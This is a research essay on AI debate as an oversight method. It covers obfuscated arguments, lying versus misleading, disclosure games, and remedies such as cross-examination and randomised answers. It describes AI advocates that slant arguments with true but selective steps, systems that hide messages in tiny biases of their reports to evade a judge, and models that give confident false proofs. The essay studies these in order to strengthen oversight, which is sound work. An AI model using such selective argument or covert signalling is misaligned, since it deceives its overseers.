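Models already produce long false arguments without any instruction to mislead. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) discusses First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers had never been public. Early 2026 systems, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, often responded with long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong in substance, when they could have answered "I don't know."

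Lean can settle such cases without an opposing debater because a program checks every inference. Checking a million steps takes computing time rather than human attention, and one false step makes the check fail. An advocate who must submit a Lean proof therefore can't pass off an obfuscated argument as a proof.

Requiring machine-checked proofs would also settle the dispute over the factors of RSA-2048. The honest side could supply a checked proof that the primality test is reliable, and the judge could run the test. The other side could no longer claim that the proof contained an unidentified mistake, and it couldn't produce checked proofs of all its claims about the ranges.

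As in doubly-efficient debate, the drawback is that somebody has to write out the complete argument, and an expert or model that relies on experience may not have one. A failed attempt at formal verification is also weak evidence of error, because a sound step may be hard to translate into formal language. *FaithSieve* tries a compromise, using formal checks as evidence of where an ordinary written proof first goes wrong.

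The checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what the author says in English. Somebody still has to read the definitions and the final theorem, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. Outside mathematics, the gap is wider. Lean can verify that a program satisfies a specification, but not that the specification is what the user needed, or that the studies in a review should count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest, which leaves those judgements to the debaters, along with the claim that the mathematics applies to the case at hand.

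Formally checking a result does not check the prose around it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, notes that much of a mathematics paper is text that describes and motivates the results, and that this text can mislead too. It mentions a recent AI-assisted proof, with a Lean version, that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An introduction that played down the force could lead readers to believe that the same is known for a fluid with no outside force, and Lean would not detect the problem.

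## What a rule of honesty does and does not exclude

An introduction that plays down an awkward assumption can mislead readers about a correct proof without containing a false sentence. Long arguments can mislead in the same way, and a ban on lying would not prevent it. How much of this a rule of honesty prevents depends on what the rule covers. Under *step-level honesty*, an advocate asserts a step only if it believes that step. Under *whole-argument honesty*, the argument as a whole must also not create a belief that the advocate considers false or unwarranted.

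In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) draws a similar distinction for single sentences. A liar knowingly says something false in order to deceive, while a deliberately misleading speaker uses a true statement to lead the audience into a false belief. Saul's examples are "I'm an expert on statistics", which would be a lie if she said it, and "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel", which is true but suggests that she is an expert.

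### Asserting 128 leaves

The construction from formal logic described earlier splits a false claim into one true subclaim and one false one, and nobody can tell which is which. After seven rounds of splitting, the tree has 128 leaves, exactly one of them false. The advocate can reasonably give each leaf a 127/128 (99.2%) chance of being true. Most people would assert something they were that sure of without feeling dishonest. An advocate that obeys step-level honesty can therefore sincerely assert every leaf, though it knows the conclusion they imply is false.

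The claims higher up the tree are harder to assert:

| Rounds of splitting | Claims at this level | Chance that a given claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (the conclusion) | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 96.9% |
| 6 | 64 | 98.4% |
| 7 | 128 | 99.2% |

In a recursive debate, the advocate normally states the conclusion first and then the claims that support it. If step-level honesty applied to all of these, the advocate would break the rule with its first sentence. It can follow the rule by leaving out the upper part of the tree, for example by giving the judge only a list of leaves and letting the judge draw the conclusion.

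Debates often assign each side an answer, though, so a rule of honesty may not cover the conclusion. Saul's fuller definition of lying, quoted from her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, applies only when speakers take themselves to be in a "warranting context", where they guarantee the truth of what they say. Few people think that a barrister personally guarantees a client's innocence. An advocate in a debate could likewise vouch only for the leaves of its argument and not for its assigned answer, so the rule has to specify which claims the advocate vouches for.

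The two claims at 50% raise a different difficulty because the advocate neither believes nor disbelieves them. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, discusses such assertions, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit when the speaker hides a lack of concern for the truth. Webber notes that asking whether such a claim is true may only produce more bullshit, and recommends asking whether the speaker believes it. An honest advocate would have to reply that it had no idea whether the claim was true, and the judge would then know how little support there was for the claim at the top of the tree.

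### The lottery and the preface

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1961 that a set of reasonable beliefs can be certain to contain a false one. Suppose that it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 99%. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it is then rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Under the principle of *agglomeration*, someone who rationally believes two things separately may rationally believe them together. Applying this principle ticket by ticket leads to the belief that every ticket will lose, although one is certain to win. The obfuscated tree has the same structure, with 128 leaves in place of the tickets and the false leaf in place of the winner.

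Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, reached a similar result without a probability threshold. His example was a mathematics textbook whose author, Raymond Wilder, apologised in the preface for the errors it contained. Wilder believed each statement in the book, but he also had good reason to believe that at least one was false, since careful authors usually turn out to have made mistakes. (The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.) Makinson tentatively concluded that each of these beliefs was rational but the whole set was not. Kyburg, by contrast, thought people could rationally hold beliefs that can't all be true, and he rejected agglomeration to avoid the contradiction.

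Neither solution entitles a judge to accept the conclusion of the 128-leaf argument. On Kyburg's view, the judge may believe every leaf but may not simply combine them. On Makinson's, the advocate's leaves and its disbelief in the conclusion do not form a rational set. The obfuscating advocate needs the judge to combine the leaves. Makinson's later paper, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, treats the joining of uncertain conclusions as a "lossy" rule that can still be useful if people allow for what it loses.

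The loss in this case depends on how the doubts are related. If the 128 leaves were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be about 37%. If a single mishap would make them all false together, it would be 99.2%. In the obfuscated tree it is zero, because exactly one leaf is false, as the advocate knows. A judge who hears only that each leaf is 99.2% likely to be true can't tell these cases apart.

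The advocate can do this comfortably only when the argument is long. With only two leaves, it would be asserting two claims it knows can't both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that paradoxes come in small sets for a similar reason, because people tolerate an inconsistency spread over many beliefs but notice one confined to a few.

Wilder warned readers in his preface, but the obfuscating advocate gives no such warning. A rule requiring honesty about the whole argument would make the advocate add one, which in this case would have to admit that one of the 128 leaves is false and that the conclusion therefore fails. An honest advocate with a sound argument would also have to give a warning, perhaps admitting a 5% chance of a mistake somewhere. A dishonest rival could exaggerate the importance of that admission, so the judge needs to know how likely a mistake is, not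 merely that one is possible.

Witnesses already promise to follow something like both rules. Webber (2023) suggests that an oath to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth" may change how lying and misleading compare morally. "Nothing but the truth" corresponds roughly to step-level honesty. Whole-argument honesty is less demanding than "the whole truth", since an advocate may omit any fact whose absence does not mislead.

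### True steps and a bad inference

The leaves of the 128-leaf argument imply its conclusion, but one of them is false. Recursion can't catch a selective argument because every leaf is true, even though together the leaves don't justify the conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano added a *meta-question* to the rules to counter such misleading implications. In every round, the debaters can also dispute which side's answer looks better given what both have said so far in that round. If the advocate's claims are correct but don't support its answer, the rival can make this the subject of the next round and explain why the claims mislead. An earlier version of the rules allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument, but a debater had to fit all its objections into 250 characters.

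Suppose an advocate claims that most studies of a drug favour it. There are 60 studies, 20 of which favour the drug, and the advocate accurately describes 12 of those 20. If the debaters recurse into any of the 12, they will find a true report. On the meta-question, the rival only needs to say that 40 of the 60 studies do not favour the drug. If the advocate disputes the count, the rival can list the studies the advocate left out, and the debate can move to any that the advocate contests.

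The correction matters a lot to a judge who had assumed that the 12 studies were typical. If only 20 of 60 favoured the drug, a random draw of 12 would contain only favourable ones about once in eleven million tries. The judge would therefore have been almost certain that most of the studies were favourable. A judge who knows that the advocate picked the studies learns only that at least 12 favourable studies exist.

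Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives a simpler case. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads a third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

- It is about 89% if the speaker decided on those three flips before seeing the results.
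- It is about 59% if the speaker always reports three heads when there are at least three, and picks them at random.
- It is about 6% if the speaker reports every head, because the other seven flips must then have been tails.

The sentence is the same in all three cases, and it is true. Yudkowsky's point is that listeners learn both that the flips were heads and that this speaker chose to say so. Listeners still shouldn't ignore the report altogether. As dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, for many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case. If only three studies had favoured the drug, the advocate could not have truthfully cited 12.

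Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as useful as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, because one or the other has a reason to mention each piece of evidence. He is less hopeful about questions with many sides. The 60-study case suits debate well because the rival has a motive to count the missing studies and can describe the omission in a few words.

The meta-question works much less well when the slant is spread out. A review of 60 studies involves many small decisions, such as whether to include a trial that lost a quarter of its patients, or which of two measures of recovery to use. Suppose the advocate makes forty such decisions, all defensible, and each time takes the option that makes the drug look better. If a neutral reviewer would give the drug a 50% chance of beating the existing treatment, and each choice adds one percentage point, the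 advocate ends up at 90%.

A rival who raises the meta-question about one of these choices can show that it slants the result by one point. The advocate can give a respectable reason for the choice, and even if the judge sides with the rival, the resulting 89% still favours the drug. The debate follows a single path, so the other 39 choices never come up.

The rival could instead ask about the pattern of choices. If the two options were equally defensible every time, and a fair reviewer had no preference between them, all forty choices would favour the drug in about one review in a trillion. But the judge would need some way to confirm which side each choice had favoured, and a careful advocate could favour the drug less often. With 25 choices for the drug and 15 against, the advocate would still gain ten points, and a fair reviewer would get a result at least that favourable about one time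 in thirteen. The small skews that Holland and colleagues analyse add up in a similar way.

### Asking the advocate what it knows

Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when pursuers who did not recognise him asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past. PhilPapers' *Lying vs Misleading* gives this as a case of misleading without lying. It worked because the pursuers did not go on to ask whether he was Athanasius, which would have forced him to lie, confess or say something obviously evasive.

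According to Webber, people who have caught someone misleading them should stop trusting what that person's statements suggest, but they can still trust the statements themselves and ask directly for the missing information. If they have caught someone lying, asking directly doesn't help because they can't trust the answer.

Webber's example is a television interview in which the journalist Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British home secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times in two minutes. Howard never said yes or no, and viewers could infer much of what they wanted to know from his refusal. On Webber's reading, Howard would rather let viewers see that he had been trying to mislead them than risk being caught in a lie.

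Paxman knew exactly what to ask, but a rival in a debate may not. Webber therefore also recommends a catch-all question, which he credits to the philosopher Jonathan Adler: "to the best of your knowledge, are there other relevant facts?" The rival could similarly ask the advocate what it knows that counts against its own conclusion. Step-level honesty is enough to make this question effective, because an advocate that answers "nothing" when it knows something has said something false. The advocate can refuse to answer, but the judge will see the refusal.

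The question works on each of the arguments above, and neither the rival nor the judge would have to find a faulty step. The advocate with 128 leaves would have to admit that one of them is false. The advocate with 12 studies would have to mention the 40 unfavourable ones. The advocate that made 40 judgement calls would have to admit that it had taken the drug's side every time.

A rule of honesty also helps an honest advocate, whose long argument may otherwise look like an obfuscated one. An advocate with a sound argument can truthfully say that it knows of no flaw, but an obfuscating advocate can't.

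Barnes and colleagues considered how to handle a debater who avoids a question under cross-examination in the physics debates. The opponent can rephrase the question to remove any reasonable objection and then quote the evasive answers to the judge. A debater who refuses to say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to use that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. Some refusals are innocent, as when the answer would reveal a patient's identity, so the judge has to consider the reason given.

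This relies on the advocate being honest, which debate was supposed to bring about. If a judge could count on truthful answers, the rival could ask whether the advocate believed its conclusion, and the obfuscated arguments problem would disappear. The goal of Barnes and Christiano's research is for models to "honestly tell us everything they know". A model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also say what those consequences are.

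An advocate that denies knowing anything unfavourable makes a claim about its own knowledge, and the rival may be unable to disprove it. There may be a log if the advocate saw a failed test run, but if it only suspects that its conclusion is false, the rival may have nothing to show the judge, even when the rival is a copy of the same model and has the same suspicion.

People have a reason to evade rather than lie because others will remember the lie. A trained model has no reputation to protect, unless its developers give it a similar reason to avoid lying, for instance by making a proven lie lose the debate, as the rules of the physics trials did. Webber's argument is also a philosophical one about what people have good reason to do, illustrated by a single interview, so it can't establish how often they avoid lying.

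Saul disagrees with Webber about how people who are going to deceive should do it. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she argues that misleading someone is morally no better than lying, other things being equal, and that a person who feels a need to deceive might as well lie. She rejects the defence that a misled listener shares the blame for drawing the wrong conclusion, just as a mugger is no less guilty because the victim carelessly walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. According to the argument summarised in Diversity Reading List's *Better Lie*, misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means.

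These arguments favour holding an advocate to whole-argument honesty, since the advocate can't excuse itself by saying that the judge drew the false conclusion. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, also counts some speech as dishonest even when it isn't a lie. Webber's argument about credibility can still be right, because it concerns what the judge can safely rely on after catching the advocate. But he notes that a person caught misleading can still lie effectively later. An advocate that has been scrupulous about literal truth would be especially believable if it then lied about what it had left out.

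### Where the question fails

An honest answer may be as selective as the original argument. The advocate might respond to a question about the evidence against the drug by describing three small unfavourable trials and leaving out the largest one. If the rival asks whether there are other relevant facts, the advocate has to decide what is relevant. The forum post *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* makes the same point about ordinary conversation, where people who say only true things still favour truths that make them look good. Whole-argument honesty also forbids misleading answers, but somebody has to notice them. Narrow questions such as "How many trials found no benefit?" leave less room for choice because the answer is a single number, though the rival has to know enough to ask them.

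A complete answer may be too long. A coder who knew of 300 possible problems with a program would need 50 minutes to present them at ten seconds each, but the judges in the physics trials had ten minutes for the entire debate. The advocate would have to summarise, and would again be choosing what to include. Some doubts also don't fit into a list, such as an expert's feeling that an approach will turn out badly.

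Some advocates would have nothing to confess because they have persuaded themselves. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, the essay before the one about coins, compares a curious inquirer, who examines the signs on two boxes before estimating which one holds a diamond, with a clever arguer, who writes down whichever conclusion the highest bidder has paid for. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. A reviewer who badly wants a drug to work can reach a conclusion in much the same way without noticing. Each of the forty favourable choices may seem to the reviewer better justified than the alternative, and if the rival asks about them, the reviewer will sincerely defend every one. The pattern of choices is then better evidence of bias than anything the reviewer can say about it.

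An advocate may also have avoided looking for flaws in its own case. A coder who stopped testing after the first success can truthfully say that it knows of nothing wrong with the program. The rival can ask instead which tests the coder ran, which ones it skipped and when it decided to stop. As the coin example shows, the same true report can support very different conclusions depending on the procedure that produced it. Under whole-argument honesty, the coder would have to disclose how it tested without being asked, because it can expect the judge to assume that it ran the usual tests.

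Questions about procedure reveal gaps only if the advocate knows it left something out. If it never searched a database because it didn't know the database existed, it can describe its search accurately and completely and still mislead the judge. The rival then has to supply the missing evidence, and a rival that is a copy of the advocate probably hasn't heard of the database either.

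## Formal models of truthful but selective argument

Economists have a standard model of people who may withhold facts but can't lie about them, called a *disclosure game*. A sender knows something that a receiver wants to know, and can either prove it or keep quiet. The sender is in the advocate's position and the receiver in the judge's. The textbook prediction is that the sender ends up revealing everything (Frechette 2017, slides about a laboratory experiment).

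In the experiment, an urn holds two blue balls and one red ball. The receiver wins $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver says red. When messages are verifiable, the sender must tell the truth or send no message. A sender who sees a red ball has an incentive to say so, so the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue.

The same reasoning works when the hidden fact can take many values. Suppose an advocate knows what percentage of studies favour a drug, and the judge considers every percentage equally likely. If the judge assumed 50% whenever the advocate kept quiet, every advocate with a better figure would speak up. Silence would then mean less than 50%, so the judge should assume 25%, and advocates with 30% or 40% would speak up too. Eventually the judge treats silence as a sign of the worst possible result. Economists call this *unravelling*,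 and it requires the judge to know that the advocate has the figure. If advocates often haven't counted the studies, the judge can't tell whether a silent advocate has a bad figure or no figure.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. A judge who reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need a second party. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed judge, but they found that it can reduce or even remove the need for a shrewd and knowledgeable judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a condition under which all the information is revealed, namely that some party wants the true state of the world known, whatever that state is. A debate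 over a yes-or-no question seems to meet this condition, because one side always gains if the judge learns the true answer.

These results assume that somebody knows the missing fact, can show it with little effort, and has a judge with time to take it in. With long arguments, at least one of these assumptions often fails. In an obfuscated argument, nobody knows which step is false, so nobody can disclose it. In other cases, a reviewer may know that a program fails when thousands of people use it at once, but need a week of testing to show it.

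Even when both debaters know all the evidence, a judge with limited time may not learn which way most of it points. Suppose 60 studies of a drug exist and the judge has time for only 12 from each debater. If the advocate presents favourable studies and the rival unfavourable ones, the judge sees 12 of each whether the drug did well in 12 of the 60 studies or in 48. The rival could get around this by stating how many studies were unfavourable, but the judge would then have to trust that number or check it.

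Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who must decide whether to accept a speaker's request. The merits of the request depend on two facts, and the listener can check only one of them. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that gives the listener the best chance of deciding correctly, where a rule specifies which fact to check after each possible message and when to accept the request. The listener commits to a rule before hearing the case, as the designer of a debate does.

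A judge with so little time can't assume that the advocate has shown its strongest fact. *Selected Facts* describes a related model in which the speaker always wants a yes, while the listener wants to say yes only if the facts are good enough on average. In the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, she sometimes shows a fact other than her strongest.

### Debates that can only reveal facts

Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) applied similar ideas to AI debate. In their *feature debates*, a long list of numbers, called features, describes the world completely. Both debaters know the whole list, and each gives an answer to a question about it. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to a fixed number each. The judge updates its beliefs correctly after each revelation and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to its final belief.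 The model generalises the experiment in which two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit.

Debaters cannot make false reports in these debates. Kovařík and Carey justify this restriction by arguing that the opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then test that feature and penalise the liar. Debaters can mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal. The judge treats those features as if nobody had chosen them, the same mistake as in the earlier example of the report of three heads in ten coin flips.

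If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, debate leads to the truth, because either side can reveal them all. If it depends on one more feature than that, the judge's final belief can be completely wrong in the worst case.

An honest debater can lose when a question is *unfair*, meaning that one side needs many more revelations than the other. Suppose the question is whether a program works, and all 20 of its functions do. The judge initially gives each function an independent, even chance of working. With 12 turns, the honest debater can show that 12 functions work, but the judge still knows nothing about the other eight and puts the chance that all 20 work at 1 in 256. The opponent, who says that the program is faulty, wins by spending its turns on irrelevant facts.

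In a recursive debate, the honest debater could claim that all 20 functions work and leave the opponent to name a faulty one. Kovařík and Carey left such claims out of their model but thought they were critical for debate to succeed. These claims shift the burden of proof to the opponent, which faces the obfuscated arguments problem if there is a fault it can't find.

A dishonest debater can also stall. In Kovařík and Carey's construction, the answer depends partly on a rare problem that has an equally rare fix. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. Some problems take several turns to answer. For instance, a reviewer might truthfully say that a function doesn't check for empty input, and the coder might need three turns to show that each of the three places that call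 it does. If each side has 12 turns, four such points would use up all of the coder's turns, even though both sides said only true things.

Other questions leave the judge undecided until the end. If the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of features equal 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge stays at 50% until it sees the last one. If 1s are rare, the judge can become very confident after every revelation and reverse its opinion after the next. Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting such cases by changing who speaks last. If the judge ends at 30% with one order and 70% with the other, at least one of the two results is off by at least 20 points, because no true answer is less than 20 points from both.

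Debates are simpler when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each piece shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount, both debaters present their strongest pieces first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The remaining error depends on the evidence neither side had time to present. If each piece is weaker than the one before, the judge can sometimes stop early. For example, a debater who is ten points behind with four turns left can't catch up if their last argument was worth two points.

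By the same reasoning, many weak pieces of evidence can together have a large effect that a short debate misses. Suppose 1,000 pieces of evidence bear on a question and each debater presents 12. Even if none of the remaining 976 could change the odds by more than 1%, together they could change the odds by a factor of more than 16,000 if they all pointed the same way. Short debates come close to the truth when importance falls off quickly in a known order, for example if the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation, the second for at most a quarter, and so on.

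Kovařík and Carey list stalling and selective evidence among the ways a debate can fail. Their suggested remedies include giving the judge an exam afterwards to measure how much the debate improved the judge's understanding, and holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, much like the meta-question in Barnes and Christiano's rules. They warn that the second debate may be harder to judge than the first. The model assumes that both debaters know every feature and play perfectly, so it can't represent a flaw that neither can find. It shows the effect of selection alone when the rival knows exactly what the advocate has left out, and even then the judge can reach the wrong answer.

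### Small shifts that add up

Holland and colleagues study advocates that win with the right answer while conveying something else. In their example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, the advocate shows that it is, but slants the evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

The model is the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the advocate states a probability at each step. The permitted error depends on a constant K, which is 1 when the final result shifts by no more than the largest error in any step. In that case, the rival objects if its own estimate differs from the advocate's by 1/300 or more.

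This tolerance is necessary because honest estimates from samples also vary, but it lets an advocate send a hidden message by adding a small amount to every report for "yes" and subtracting it for "no". When K is 1, any shift below 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points, passes. The advocate's chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of its chance under honest reporting.

Holland and colleagues prove that the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift multiplied by the number of rounds, until nothing remains to convey. (Their discussion leaves out the square, but the theorem and its proof include it.) Because of the square, tiny shifts take a very long time to matter. Suppose the true probability of each step is 50%, and a reader who knows the advocate's scheme counts the answers. By a standard calculation for biased coins, which is not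 in the paper, a shift of 1/2400 would let the reader guess the message correctly this often:

| Rounds | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 5,760,000 | 98% |

A challenge can give the judge more information than the answers do. Normally the judge sees only the yes-or-no results, but when a report is disputed, the judge sees the exact number. An honest estimate from a known number of samples must be one of a known set of fractions, and the shift moves it off that set in one direction. In the proof, the judge can recover the entire message from this single number.

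As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let the rival object to the average error over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a constant shift does not. When K is 1, a window of 256 rounds lets the rival catch a shift of 1/2400, the largest that could pass before. An advocate who persists with such a shift wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest advocate with a true claim still wins at least three in five.

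A constant shift of this size would take millions of rounds to convey its message, and the window check would detect it long before then. But by Holland and colleagues' formula, the judge would need about 44 million verdicts for each of the 256 rounds, or about 11 billion in total. An advocate could also shift its reports up and down in an agreed pattern, so that the average shift in each window stayed near zero. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and does not make the record of a debate confidential.

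Holland and colleagues' results concern slightly inaccurate reports, so they don't apply directly to an advocate whose every step is true. A footnote in the paper suggests how to define an advocate who aims to produce a particular false belief in the listener, but Holland and colleagues do not analyse that case.

Only one example in the paper, about searching a list, involves pure selection. In a software version of it, a program has four bugs, three in one module and one in the other, and someone asks an AI system to find any bug. If the system looks in random places and reports the first bug it finds, that bug will be in the module with more bugs three times in four. Any of the four bugs is a correct answer, but the location of the reported bug is also evidence about which module has more.

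The system can use this to send a message by searching one module more often. Holland and colleagues point out that every answer would still be correct. The system could also mislead users this way. If both modules had equally many bugs but the system searched the payments module three times as often, it would report a payments bug three times in four. A user who assumed the search was random would conclude that the payments module had more bugs.

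### Checking for a false step and checking for a slant

None of these papers compares the difficulty of finding a hidden false step with that of measuring a slant, but sampling arithmetic gives a rough answer. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks steps at random without repeating any, finding it takes about 500 checks on average. Now suppose every step is true, but the advocate made 1,000 choices in building the argument and often favoured its own side. By checking 100 choices at random, the judge can estimate the share that favoured the advocate to within about ten percentage points, 19 times out of 20. In an argument with a million steps, finding the false one would take about 500,000 checks, but measuring the slant would still take about 100.

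The estimate is useful only if the judge knows what share of choices a fair reviewer would make in favour of the same side. That share is half if the two options are equally good every time. But if the evidence favours a drug, a fair reviewer will make more than half of the choices in its favour. The judge might get a benchmark from a second reviewer who faces the same choices without knowing which option helps which side.

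Long arguments also allow slants too small to measure this way. An advocate who makes 520 of 1,000 choices in its own favour has a net gain of 40, the same as when it made all 40 choices its own way in the earlier drug review. To estimate the share of favourable choices to within two points, the judge would need to check about 700 of the 1,000. Even then, a fair reviewer would make at least 520 choices in the drug's favour in about one in nine reviews.

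### Whether the guarantees of prover-estimator debate carry over

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from a false step that nobody can find, but does it also protect against true steps chosen to favor one side? Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantees relative to human verdicts on the leaves and a rule, known to everyone in advance, that turns the answers to subclaims into an answer to the claim. For example, the rule may require every subclaim to be true, or it may take a majority vote.

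Suppose the rule is that a drug works if most of the studies on the advocate's list favour it. Only 20 of the 60 studies favour the drug, and the estimator correctly gives almost no chance that it works. The advocate says this estimate is too low and lists 12 of the favourable studies. An honest estimator has to agree that all 12 reports are true. The rule then implies that the drug works, which contradicts the opening estimate. With the stakes described earlier, the advocate gets a reward of about 1/64, roughly four times the starting reward it missed by giving the wrong answer. An estimator trained against such advocates would learn to agree that the drug works.

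Requiring arguments to be stable doesn't help either. The earlier review, in which two-thirds of the studies favoured the drug, has a stability constant of 4. A list on which every study favours the drug has a constant of only 2, so leaving out the unfavourable studies makes an argument look more robust.

The theorem assumes that the rule gives the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. A rule that ignores omissions violates this assumption, so the selective argument is not a counterexample. The guarantee can cover an omission if the rule requires a subclaim about it. If the advocate must also claim that its list of studies includes every study in a public registry, the selective argument contains a false subclaim. For a complete list on which every study is favourable, the extra subclaim only raises the constant from 2 to 3.

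Somebody still has to think of the question in advance, and some slanted arguments omit nothing that a question could cover. In the review with forty defensible choices, the rule would require the judge to decide whether a neutral reviewer would have made the same choices, which the judge may be unable to do. Li and colleagues' newer rule has the same limit, because a person who accepts the one-sided list as a valid way to decide the issue will also accept the conclusion.

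### Making the advocate choose at random

Pfau and Irving have proposed a remedy that doesn't require anyone to recognise a slanted choice. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), they consider tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing code or advising on research. A system with a hidden aim can select, from among the good answers, those that serve that aim. Their example is a system that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. They would train the system in a game that rewards it for being unpredictable:

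1. The rival secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. The advocate gives an answer without seeing the test.
3. If the test doesn't label the answer evil, the advocate wins.
4. If it does, the rival wins only by producing an answer that scores about as well and passes.

Suppose a user asks for 12 of the 60 drug studies, and any 12 would be acceptable. If the advocate always listed favourable ones, the rival could choose a test that rejects lists with ten or more favourable studies, then easily offer an equally acceptable list that passes. The advocate does best by choosing at random from all the acceptable lists. If 20 of the 60 studies were favourable, a random list would fail this test about once in nine thousand tries.

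With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium has the advocate choosing evenly among all the high-scoring answers. Pfau and Irving guarantee only that at least half of the advocate's answers are good, which is weaker than the drug example suggests. They assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score, for example because the bad answer is a good one with a subtle flaw that someone could remove.

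They considered rewarding varied output alone, but programs with different variable names can still contain the same vulnerability. In their game, the rival's tests could be short written descriptions, which can capture properties that matter for safety without depending on such trivial differences.

One reader objected that the advice example describes ordinary underperformance. If only one of two pieces of advice mentioned the overlooked problem, a judge would prefer that one, provided the judge could recognise the problem once it was pointed out. A rival in a debate could point it out. On this view, randomness is needed mainly where people can't recognise the problem even after a good explanation. The reply added cases in which the harm comes from many steps that each look harmless in isolation.

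The same reader also thought the game could make a good advocate worse, because the rival could choose a test that labels harmless answers evil, which would push the advocate towards harmful ones about half the time. According to the reply, most possible tests have nothing to do with safety, so an advocate with no hidden aim would mostly face irrelevant ones. An advocate with a hidden aim would struggle to serve it consistently across many questions. But by the reply's own account, keeping the total chance of any harmful answer low would require a very strong assumption, which probably doesn't hold for hidden vulnerabilities in code.

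The reader preferred penalising a system for departing from what a person would have written. The reply was that this penalty would hold the system back once it surpassed human ability and would require a steady supply of human examples. The game also depends on an accurate score, because if the judge's scoring favours one-sided lists, choosing at random among the highest-scoring lists will still produce one-sided ones.

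Pfau and Irving said it was unclear whether their game would work with limited computing power and data. The reply to another reader proposed training a model to write code with vulnerabilities, training it further with the game, and checking whether the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

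## Experiments on misleading people with true statements

In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters who can only reveal facts can still lead a judge to the wrong answer. Several studies have measured similar effects on people and language models. Each study's relevance to debate depends on whether a rival answered the speaker, whether that rival had enough knowledge and time, and whether the argument was long enough to make the misleading part hard to find.

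### True answers in a negotiation

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) studies paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. It opens with a 1998 interview in which President Bill Clinton, asked about Monica Lewinsky, said that there "is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the statement true.

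In a survey of 184 executives taking a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, 52% said they paltered (misled people with true statements) in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright that often. While 32% considered their own palters honest, only 5% considered their own lies honest.

The survey figures need a caveat. Francesca Gino was one of the paper's five authors, and Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, has reported evidence of fraud in other papers of hers. Gino denies wrongdoing. Her four co-authors describe how they got their data on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* page. Three say that she was involved in collecting data for the survey of executives but not for any other study in the paper, and the fourth did not know. If the three are right, there is less reason to doubt the experiments on prices and beliefs than the 52%.

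In one experiment, 80 students each negotiated the sale of a piece of land, face to face, with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The sellers were instructed to ask whether the buyer planned to develop it commercially, which the buyer did. Some buyers admitted it and others lied. The rest gave a misleading but true answer, starting with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

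| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated after sellers learned the truth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

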